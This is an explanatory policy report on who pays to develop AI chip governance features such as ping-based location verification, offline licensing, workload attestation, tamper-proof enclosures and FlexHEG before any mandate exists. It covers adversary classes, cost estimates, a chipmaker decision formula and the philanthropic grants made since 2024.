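# Who pays for preparing AI chip governance before any mandate exists

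## What chip governance features are and the stages they must pass

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China, but exporters and officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

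A governance feature is a function that lets outsiders verify or limit how a chip is used. Engineers could build it into new chips or add it to existing ones through an update. It can be in the chip itself, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device), its other software or its enclosure. Technical papers call such a feature a "hardware-enabled mechanism", or HEM. A governed chip is one that ships with a working governance feature. The most immediate use is export control, and some researchers hope that the same features could one day let rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI.

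As of September 2026, no US law required chipmakers to include such features. Anyone who wants them ready before a mandate exists must therefore pay for the engineering without a guaranteed customer. Possible funders include philanthropists, government research agencies, public purchasers, chipmakers and investors. How far their money goes depends on the feature and on how much work it takes to turn an idea on paper into a working system in thousands of data centres.

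### The main features

Location verification lets a chip prove roughly where it is. In the favoured method, servers at known locations, called landmarks, exchange short signed messages ("pings") with the chip and time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because its signals have difficulty reaching the inside of a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Chipmakers can retrofit ping-based verification to existing chips. Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU already has the necessary security hardware, and a firmware and software update could probably supply the rest.

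Offline licensing ties a chip's performance to a licence, a small file cryptographically signed by a chipmaker or regulator. The licence allows a set amount of work, which a meter on the chip tracks by counting operations or clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. The fastest way to introduce licensing is through firmware on existing chips, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers that version vulnerable to physical attack on a single weak point. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks throughout future chips, each of which checks for a valid authorisation. Owners might also reinstall old firmware that lacks the licence check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as probably too weak, so a dependable version could require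 new chips.

Workload attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about the computation it has run, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The statement leaves out the code and the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. They also have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of the processor that can attest to what happens inside it. A basic version could therefore be added to existing chips. A version that covers whole clusters and resists tampering by an owner with physical access needs hardware work that nobody has finished. Some researchers would rather verify workloads from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices on the network cables that log random samples of the traffic between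 parts of a cluster.

Tamper-resistant enclosures protect the other features. A housing around the chip, circuit board or rack contains a fine electrical mesh, and breaking the mesh erases the secret keys inside. Cheaper designs use seals that only show an inspector that somebody has opened the enclosure. Enclosures can be added to chips already in use, but they must let heat escape and give technicians access.

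FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, combines several of these ideas. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, between the chip and the outside world. It reads everything that goes in and out, signs claims about it, and can enforce rules such as a cap on the computation in a training run. The rules can change through firmware updates, which might need the signatures of several governments. The processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrives. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) mention a proof of concept that uses off-the-shelf parts and costs less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend that prototype to meet the full security requirements, and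 they expected the research and development to take several years.

### Three classes of adversary

All of these features must work even if the chip's owner wants them to fail. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sorts such owners into three classes, and later work has largely kept these classes.

A minimal adversary, such as an ordinary American technology company, spends little on attacks and very much wants to avoid discovery. A covert adversary puts substantial resources into cheating but still wants to hide it. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges this kind of cheating. The alleged scheme placed non-working replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, where inspectors expected to find machines that had already gone to China, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).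 An overt adversary, typically a hostile state, spends very heavily and does not care who finds out.

The class of adversary determines how much testing somebody has to pay for. IAPS pairs minimal adversaries with basic security measures, covert ones with "exceptionally secure" software or hardware, and overt ones with provable security. Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises donors, concludes in its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* that the features are useful mainly against covert adversaries, because a decent chance of detection is enough to deter them. In its view, governments can check minimal adversaries without special hardware, and overt adversaries will probably break whatever they are given. IAPS is a little more hopeful about the overt class, since even a breakable feature raises the cost of running an illicit cluster and catches occasional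 mistakes.

If this is right, a funder concerned about smuggling has to pay for more than a demonstration. Export enforcement mostly deals with covert adversaries, and confidence that a device can resist them comes from having skilled people try to break it in a laboratory.

### One feature through five stages

A governance feature passes through five stages: design, prototype, adversarial test, product integration and fleet deployment. Ping-based location verification has gone further than most features, so it is a good example of what each stage involves.

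Design begins with a threat model, which states who will attack and how, and a calculation of how far the chip could be from a landmark. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a one-way trip takes T milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × T kilometres from the landmark. IAPS works through an example with a landmark in Osaka. For a chip in Tokyo, the one-way trip takes 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres and makes a location in China implausible. If the owner has secretly moved the chip to Shanghai, the trip takes 24.24 milliseconds. The limit is then 4,848 kilometres, which no longer excludes China and gives an investigator a reason to ask questions.

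A smuggler has to make the chip's replies faster, because slowing them only makes the chip look further away. One way is to use dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. This can work because practical systems often calibrate their distance estimates to ordinary traffic, which travels well below the physical speed limit. Laser or radio links might even carry signals faster than light travels in fibre. A designer can guard against all of these by assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS found from some experiments with real ping times that this assumption would quite often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time.

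This kind of work costs little beyond researchers' time. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million across its call, which covered designs, prototypes, enclosures, adversarial tests and conferences, so a single design or prototype would probably cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million. Longview favoured mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years.

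The prototype stage tests whether the design runs on a real chip. A rudimentary version already works on the H100. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy listed what an initial prototype still lacked. Its response time needed to come down, for example to under 5 milliseconds. Each millisecond of processing inside a round trip adds about 100 kilometres to the distance estimate, so 5 milliseconds alone would use up the 500 kilometres that Longview treated as the outer limit of useful accuracy. The prototype also depended on the server's central processor (CPU) being secure. GPUs generally cannot exchange messages with the landmarks themselves, so the CPU relays them, and a compromised CPU with access to the GPU's credentials could answer in its place.

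In the adversarial test, an independent team tries to cheat. It can delay or speed up messages, take over landmarks, or open the chip and extract the secret key that identifies it to the landmarks. Key theft would be the most damaging, because a computer in a permitted country could then respond in place of a chip that is somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider such extraction possible for an attacker with physical access. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key, and their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. These results are encouraging but early, and no independent team appears to have published an attack on the H100 prototype itself.

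Longview funded such tests through the same call and suggested using a dedicated team of attackers, a closed competition among vetted experts, or a competition open to all. The timing of the tests matters as much as their budget, because some hardware flaws can't be repaired once the chip is made and can only be fixed in the next design.

Outside laboratories can suggest designs, but the chipmaker must do the product integration. Each chip needs a unique key, ideally installed at the factory, and secure storage for it. The firmware must respond to landmarks without giving attackers a new way into the machine. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million, and they list the method among those that could be implemented in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of two to four years. The shorter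 estimate looks more plausible now than it did in 2025, since Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing this type of location verification, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

Fleet deployment is the stage that never ends. An unsigned memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the routine. Operators rent landmark servers, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries, and have the landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. Chip owners open their firewalls to the traffic. The landmarks ping a chip about 20 times, keep the fastest result, and flag the chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days. Somebody must also maintain the certificates that tie each key to a chip, and preferably a registry of who owns each chip. The system still cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip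 without power or a network connection cannot reply.

Estimates of the running cost differ widely. IAPS thought that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on that report, put the cost of the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They may be assuming a denser network, since $2.5 million a year would maintain roughly 400 to 1,250 servers at IAPS's prices. The larger budget could be reasonable, because their memo cites research that needed 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States for a precision of around 100 kilometres. Either sum would be a small expense for a chipmaker but a large recurring one for a charity.

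### When a feature needs new silicon

Location verification is cheap compared with more demanding features. The main obstacle to those features is the work they require from specialists inside the companies that design the chips, not physical space on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that 10,000 added blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. A feature that misses one chip generation has to wait for the next.

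CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of involved technical effort. A rough conversion to dollars, assuming fifty engineers at a full cost of $400,000 a year each, gives $30 million over 18 months and $80 million over four years, on top of what the firm spends on the rest of the chip. Longview Philanthropy considered a seed grant of $2 million to $10 million for a focused research organisation, a time-limited non-profit team, that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. Such a team might build something convincing, but it could not put the result into Nvidia's next product.

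### Push funding, pull funding and the missing mandate

Money for this work comes in two forms. Push funding pays for research in advance, regardless of the outcome, such as through a grant to a team of attackers. Pull funding pays only when a specified result is delivered. Examples would include the public prize CNAS proposed for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips and a promise to buy governed chips that meet a set standard. Push funding suits the early stages, when nobody can specify the result yet and small teams cannot work unpaid. Pull funding leaves the risk of failure with developers, so it requires developers who can bear that risk and a clear test of whether they have succeeded.

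The prospect of a mandate motivates chipmakers much as pull funding does, but that prospect differs by feature. By September 2026, a mandate for location verification was in sight. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require it on exported AI chips, had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March. The bill gives developers of offline licensing no such prospect. Its text, as quoted in CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, rules out any reading that would require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". No comparable US rule was in sight for workload attestation either. A company that builds location checks early may be a year or two ahead of its obligations, while one that builds licensing or attestation has no date to plan for.

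## The 2024 argument that chipmakers would not pay

In 2024 chipmakers had no deadline for any governance feature. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act only in May 2025, and before that US officials had done little more than request information. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from some of the controls. In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with a section directing the Commerce Department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms, as CNAS noted in its December 2024 working paper.

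Researchers who wrote about governance features in 2024 expected chipmakers to build them into products, but most doubted that the companies would do so unprompted and looked for someone to pay or reward them. Although the researchers seldom spelled out the economics, their premises together form an argument that governance features are a public good, which a company has little reason to supply.

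### Whom the 2024 papers asked to pay

CNAS's January report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, expected chipmakers to do most of the research themselves, because the features had to work in commercial chips. It proposed to reward them through "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise a company future access to foreign markets if its chips carried a specified set of security features. For example, the department might agree not to extend export controls to more countries, or to stop presuming that it would deny the company's applications to sell to lower-risk customers in China. The name comes from advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it, but the Commerce Department would not buy anything. CNAS saw this as an advantage because export controls cost chipmakers so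 much revenue that relief from them could motivate research without public spending.

Ten days later, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper in which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues considered a similar bargain. They looked for technical solutions that would exempt products from the two export-control categories for advanced AI chips and computers containing them.

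By December, CNAS had given a concrete example in which chips would need a licence to go to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam. Officials would presume approval if a chip had secure location verification and denial if it did not. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, presents the same idea, which is meant to encourage a "race to the top" among chip firms.

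This bargain's weak point is that a chipmaker has to believe the promise for the several years the engineering takes, and export rules can change much faster than that. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration reversed an earlier restriction on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A company that had built a governance feature to regain that market would have paid for access that other sellers got without one.

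CNAS wanted government research budgets to fund work that could be done outside the chip companies. In January it proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, coordinate funding with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and with an industry research consortium. Its main example was tamper-proof enclosures, because academic and commercial security laboratories could develop them. In December it put direct public funding first among its recommendations. DARPA would take on early, risky research. The Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme, would build prototypes, and the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private consortium, would support the results until industry could adopt them. The center's operator might also run a "grand challenge" for secure mechanisms. CNAS still described government research as a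 complement to the chipmakers' own.

The FlexHEG proposals sought money from donors and research funders. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, invited funders to reuse its wording in their own calls for proposals. It also asked interested teams to send a page or two on their plans and budget, but said that it was not itself a funding call. The memo predicted that a consolidated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components at levels 2 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles (level 1) to routine operation (level 9). The aim was to reach at least level 7, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions, so even a successful effort would have left product integration to do.

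The longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), came out the same month. It urged that development begin as soon as possible but did not say who should pay, though two of its four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Petrie and colleagues repeated the appeal almost word for word in 2025.

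### Why the features look like a public good

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. National defence is the usual example. Under the 2024 argument, governance features are also public goods.

The argument starts with who benefits. If a location check stops a shipment of smuggled chips, the United States and its allies become more secure, but the chipmaker gains nothing and may lose a sale, because smugglers pay for chips too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets, and Nvidia had already been paid for them. The benefits of FlexHEG would spread even more widely. If rival states could trust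 each other's claims about AI, every country would be safer, including those that had contributed nothing.

Companies usually recover the cost of research by keeping the results to themselves, but a foreign government has no reason to trust a secret mechanism inside an American chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore wanted the FlexHEG design to be fully open source. They also put the secure processor on a separate chip, partly so that different companies' AI chips could use the same one. Both choices make the design more widely useful, but they further reduce the profit for whoever pays for the first version, since rivals can adopt it for little more than the cost of integration.

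The first company to move also bears most of the costs, most obviously engineering time. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million for one recent generation of manufacturing technology and projects more than $700 million for the next. It says major design changes usually take two to three years from concept through validation. A security feature that delays such a project could cost the company far more than the wages of the people working on the feature.

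Some features would also use part of the chip's computing capacity. In a FlexHEG cluster, the chips would have to encrypt the data they send one another. An H100 can send 900 billion bytes a second to other chips, and a standard encryption method needs about 60 operations per byte, or 54 trillion operations a second. The chip can perform about 1,980 trillion simple operations a second, so encryption would use about 3% of its capacity. Petrie and colleagues offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead, but they would need additional space and power.

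New features also bring new ways to fail. An enclosure that disables the chip when it detects an intrusion might do so by mistake, or an attacker might trigger it in thousands of machines at once. Petrie and colleagues treat both as problems that a design must solve before anyone could sell it. CSIS reports that critics of the Chip Security Act have a security concern about location verification too. They worry that a chip that "calls home" gives spies and saboteurs another way in.

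Lost foreign customers are probably the largest cost. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing claims by US experts that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation, but the suspicion alone caused a dispute. CSIS compares the case with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device that gave the US government access to the keys. European and Asian firms responded to the Clipper chip by marketing the privacy of their alternatives. CSIS found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither opposed nor endorsed the Chip Security Act in public, and that they worried less about the technical cost than about looking like an arm of US regulators. These cases are only precedents, and nobody knows how many customers would leave.

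Together, these steps give every chipmaker a reason to wait for another to go first. The problem is older than AI chips. In August 2022 the Computing Community Consortium, an American computer science body, held a workshop for security experts, economists and policy specialists on improving the design and uptake of secure hardware (Hunter, 2023, *CCC Releases Mechanism Design for Improving Hardware Security Workshop Report*). Four years later, NIST was still looking for ways to lower the economic barriers. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026) suggests partnerships, pilot programmes and suitable procurement requirements.

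The argument fits published designs and test results best, because they are public goods in the strict sense. A working feature in a particular chip is not strictly a public good, because only that chip's buyers receive it. The chipmaker still cannot charge everyone else for the side benefit, which economists call an externality. Nvidia has less to fear from free-riders copying its work than a small company would, because it sells most of the world's AI chips and would capture much of any gain to the industry. It also has the most foreign sales to lose.

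### A formula for the company's decision

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. A company invests in a governance feature now only if

C < p × A + B − L

C is the cost of developing the feature, and p is the probability of a mandate. A is the value of being ready for one, mainly the sales an unprepared company would miss. B is the commercial value of the feature without a mandate, and L is the expected loss from customers who buy elsewhere because of the feature.

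In an invented example, C is $60 million, A is $400 million, B is $20 million and L is $100 million. The company's decision depends on p as follows.

| Probability of a mandate (p) | p × A | p × A + B − L | Decision when C is $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | −$40 million | Wait |
| 25% | $100 million | $20 million | Wait |
| 35% | $140 million | $60 million | Break even |
| 50% | $200 million | $120 million | Invest |
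| 80% | $320 million | $240 million | Invest |

The break-even probability is (C + L − B) ÷ A, or 35% in this example. In 2024, a chipmaker could reasonably have put p well below that, because it had only a request for ideas and a feasibility study to go on. By March 2026, when a House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, the same company might have put p well above 35%, at least for location verification, even if the technology had not changed.

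Under the formula, if a donor paid the whole development cost, C would fall to zero, but the break-even probability would fall only from 35% to 20%. Below 20%, the company would turn down a finished feature even if it were free, because it would still expect to lose customers. If the government instead offered export access worth $150 million to any company with the feature, B would rise to $170 million, and the company would invest even if it thought a mandate impossible. This helps explain why CNAS put so much weight on export licences. Subsidised pilots would also raise B by supplying the first buyers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that development banks or dedicated AI governance funds finance such pilots in public services such as health systems, arguing that adoption limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does.

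L could easily be larger than in the example. A company that earns $50 billion a year in profit from foreign sales would lose $100 million if 0.2% of that business went elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald's estimates for location verification, which CSIS also gives, total less than $40 million over three years. CSIS adds that there would also be compliance staff, audits and similar overheads, with no clear commercial benefit. For a large chipmaker, the decision therefore depends much more on p and L than on the engineering cost.

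A is hard to estimate because it depends on what rivals do. As introduced, the Chip Security Act gave companies 180 days to start verifying chip locations. If a mandate with such a short deadline required new silicon, a company that was ready could export for two years or more while its rivals redesigned their chips. If nobody were ready, Congress or the Commerce Department would probably have to extend the deadline, so a company would lose little by having waited.

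### When the company's choice changes the odds

So far p has been something that the company takes as given. Its own decision can also change p, in either direction.

One risk for a chipmaker is that a working feature invites a mandate, because legislators hesitate to require something that nobody has built. The FlexHEG memo expressed the hope that prototypes would make adoption easier both for hardware firms and for governments that might require the technology. Under the Chip Security Act, as introduced, an initial location requirement would be followed by a second stage, in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would assess whether further mechanisms, such as protection against tampering, were feasible and could mandate them within two years. A chipmaker that had already shown that such a mechanism worked would have supplied part of the case for requiring it.

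Companies can also forestall a mandate by acting voluntarily. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want regulation must bear the cost of organising for it. A company can clean up just enough that the extra benefit of a law would no longer justify that cost, and still spend less than the law would have required. The economists also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

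Few people can judge whether a governance feature on an AI chip would resist a determined smuggler, whereas anyone can measure whether a factory has cut its emissions. So a chipmaker that wants to forestall a law has reason to offer the cheapest feature that satisfies Congress, which might be location software that a dishonest customer can leave off.

The formula needs one more term to include these effects. Let p₀ be the probability of a mandate if the company waits and p₁ the probability if it invests. Let M be the cost that a mandate imposes even on a company that is ready, such as audits, reports and lost customers. The company then invests only if

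C < p₀ × A + B − L + (p₀ − p₁) × M

With the invented numbers from before and M at $300 million, the original terms come to $80 million if p₀ is 40%. That exceeds the $60 million cost, so the company would invest. But if its success would raise the probability to 50%, the new term subtracts $30 million, leaving $50 million, and the company waits. If p₀ is 30%, the original terms come to only $40 million, and the company would wait. But if voluntary action would cut the probability to 20%, the new term adds $30 million, bringing the total to $70 million, and the company invests.

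The balance probably differs between features. A rudimentary version of location verification already runs on the H100, so a chipmaker loses little by showing that it works and might hope to influence or soften the law. With FlexHEG, feasibility is still the main uncertainty, and a chipmaker that dislikes the idea has good reason not to resolve it. Outside funders don't have that reason. A prototype funded by a charity or government agency can raise p even if chipmakers object, which makes it more valuable than its direct contribution to the engineering.

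Companies do not always want p to be low, either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several separate compliance lines, so a chipmaker might welcome such a standard if several countries were each about to impose their own rules. A company that had already built a feature would also be well placed to influence what the standard required.

### Features that customers already want

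The claim that chipmakers would not pay is strongest if B is close to zero. For several features, B is not close to zero, and the 2024 papers contain much of the evidence for this.

Data-centre operators want to know where their chips are and whether they work properly, and Nvidia now offers them monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Owners also want stolen hardware to be useless. CNAS pointed out that the security module in Apple's phones and laptops helps deter theft, and that some chip firms sell licences that let them switch off certain functions remotely. According to Petrie and colleagues, Intel has long included a small management processor in many of its chips, whose uses include preventing theft and licensing particular capabilities. These products are technically similar to location verification and offline licensing.

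Protecting AI models is probably worth more. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be very expensive to produce, and a thief could copy them in a single transfer. In December 2024 CNAS reported that leading AI developers wanted stronger physical security and confidential computing, which keeps data sealed off while a chip processes it. Current chips cannot protect weights against someone with physical access, such as a dishonest data centre employee. Workload attestation and FlexHEG have the same weakness, so research to fix it for paying customers would also help governance. CNAS did not estimate how much these customers would pay.

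Such demand could cover some of the costs of FlexHEG. Nvidia had already built encryption hardware into the H100 to protect data travelling between the GPU and the rest of the server. Petrie and colleagues thought Nvidia would probably need similar hardware for the links between GPUs, so that customers could run confidential workloads on several chips at once. If so, customers would pay for the encryption hardware, which might take up 3% of the chip. They describe FlexHEG as an extended form of confidential computing, which may be its best route to a commercial market.

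Enclosures also have a small market. In 2024 IBM and Private Machines sold devices with the highest physical security rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. GPUs give off much more heat than the processors inside those devices and have more delicate connections, so someone would still have to pay to adapt the enclosures.

Commercial and governance features can face different adversaries. A company that buys theft protection wants it to work and will keep it switched on, whereas a smuggler who owns a chip wants its governance feature to fail. Confidential computing is closer to the governance case, because a company that rents chips in someone else's data centre may be paying for protection against the chips' owner. But that company can move to another provider if the security looks weak, while a government has to worry about the very owners who choose weak security.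 Commercial demand can therefore pay for much of the mechanism but is less likely to pay for the last, most expensive part of the hardening.

### Caliptra as a counterexample

Caliptra is the clearest case of chipmakers paying for a shared security feature without a mandate. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, a small block inside a chip that checks the first software to run when the chip starts. The block also holds a unique key and uses it to sign a record of that software, so that a remote computer can confirm what is running. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed the project and announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops common standards for data-centre hardware.

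Some of the backers are also customers, which is a likely reason these companies invested even though the public-good argument implies that each would wait for the others to pay. Google and Microsoft run enormous data centres with chips from many suppliers, and a common root of trust saves them from checking a different secret design for each one. AMD and Nvidia gain a feature that their largest buyers want, and they share the cost of developing it. The benefits grow as more suppliers adopt the design, so the backers want rivals to copy it, and an open design therefore does not always discourage investment.

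Caliptra is a foundation for governance features, but it supplies only part of each.

| Feature | Who might pay for it without a mandate | What Caliptra contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Owners worried about theft | A protected key that could sign replies | Landmark servers and timed exchanges |
| Offline licensing | Chip firms that sell functions by licence | A check on which firmware starts | A meter, and a way to slow or stop the chip |
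| Workload attestation | AI developers and cloud customers | A signed record of the firmware | A record of the computation itself |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Users of cryptographic hardware | Nothing | The enclosure and its sensors |
| FlexHEG | Buyers of confidential computing | A possible starting point for the secure processor | Access to the chip's data, and enforcement of rules |

Caliptra also leaves control with the industry. The chipmaker, sometimes together with the chip's owner, decides which firmware counts as genuine. Under FlexHEG, several governments might share that decision. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to verify their suppliers' firmware, but no comparable reason to give foreign governments a say in what their chips may run.

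## Philanthropic grants since 2024 and what they built

Donors can pay for research that a chipmaker has reason to avoid, because they have no foreign customers to lose. In 2024 and 2025, two philanthropic groups invited proposals for work on governance features. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a few wealthy donors, concentrated on FlexHEG. Longview Philanthropy's later call was broader and favoured features for chips already in use. Together they expected to spend between $6 million and $14 million.

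### The FlexHEG round of late 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) sets out the terms of the earlier round. Besides the cap on training runs, the fund wanted FlexHEGs to enforce rules such as requiring a licence or a standard safety test for runs above a certain size.

The fund divided the system into parts that separate teams could build. Besides the secure processor and tamper sensors, it asked for an interlock that would force every instruction through that processor before the main chip could run it. The design also needed a power source to keep the protection working when the machine had no mains supply.

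The fund wanted the system to be secure enough that even a state, though it might break one chip, would find it too expensive to break the tens of thousands that a frontier training run needs. It also wanted chips to check compliance locally, so that nobody would have to keep a central register of chips or track where they were. The round therefore supported a quite different approach from the location checks that Congress later took up.

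Most of the components started at levels 2 to 4 on the technology readiness scale, and the fund aimed for documented prototypes at level 6 or 7 within 12 months. A typical deliverable was a working prototype, with a published video of it and all the software and schematics. Grantees had to release their work under open licences by default, but the fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident seals, which might work less well if attackers knew the design. The fund offered to pay extra for early completion. Companies and individuals from four English-speaking countries and charities from anywhere could apply until 6 October 2024.

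Four people, called recommenders, assessed the applications. Two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named. For each application, a recommender estimated how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding, and the recommenders discussed and revised these estimates during the round. The funders made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender. Software simulated many ways of delegating the money, and the funders could then adjust the result. The fund calls this the "S-Process", short for "simulation process".

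This method tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In a hypothetical example, one recommender gives an enclosure project 9 out of 10 and another gives it 1, while both give a literature survey 6. The survey has the higher average score, 6 to 5. But if each recommender can direct half of the money, the first still funds the enclosure project.

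The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated that the round would distribute $1 million to $4 million. The final recommendations it lists total slightly more than $4 million.

| Grantee | Jaan Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Blake Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
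| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
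| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

Tallinn is a programmer who helped create Skype, Borgeson co-founded the biotechnology company Recursion, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that it might add others later, so the table shows what the donors intended to pay.

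Three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, were due to receive $3.03 million, or 74% of the total. Universities were due to receive $1.02 million, or 25%. The remaining 1% was for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Earendil was the largest recipient, with $1.34 million across its two projects. Tallinn funded only companies, and the Future of Life Institute funded only universities and non-profits, probably because a charity can usually give to another charity more easily than to a business.

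The emphasis on companies makes sense for a round meant to produce prototypes within a year. University laboratories are good at finding weaknesses, but their pace depends on doctoral students and publication schedules. A company can also sell what it builds. Still, $4.1 million was a small sum for the task. It would pay about ten engineers for one year, at the $400,000 salary assumed earlier for an engineer at a chip company.

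### What the grantees have published

The fund described almost all the grants as general support. Only Earendil's were for named projects, and readers can learn little from the names. This makes it hard to match published work to particular grants. In addition, people connected with grantees used other money to produce some of the most relevant results.

TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, has the clearest public product. It claims the enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, which would stop an attacker from stealing model weights or disabling a governance feature. No independent test of this claim appears to be public. The company has advertised for two engineers and a business development lead, so it seems to be preparing to sell the enclosures as well as study them.

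Jonathan Happel of TamperSec also worked on the GPU fingerprinting method mentioned earlier, which could replace the secret key in location verification. Funding for that project came through the Pivotal Research Fellowship, not the FlexHEG round. Before a chip leaves the factory, a trusted party would run a program on it and record the results. The program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, and that order over many rounds forms the fingerprint. Later, a landmark server would send the chip a random number that changes which threads race and how long they wait. Each number produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't reuse a saved answer.

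Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two random numbers, or 480 times in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the factory record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they were right every time, although with a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

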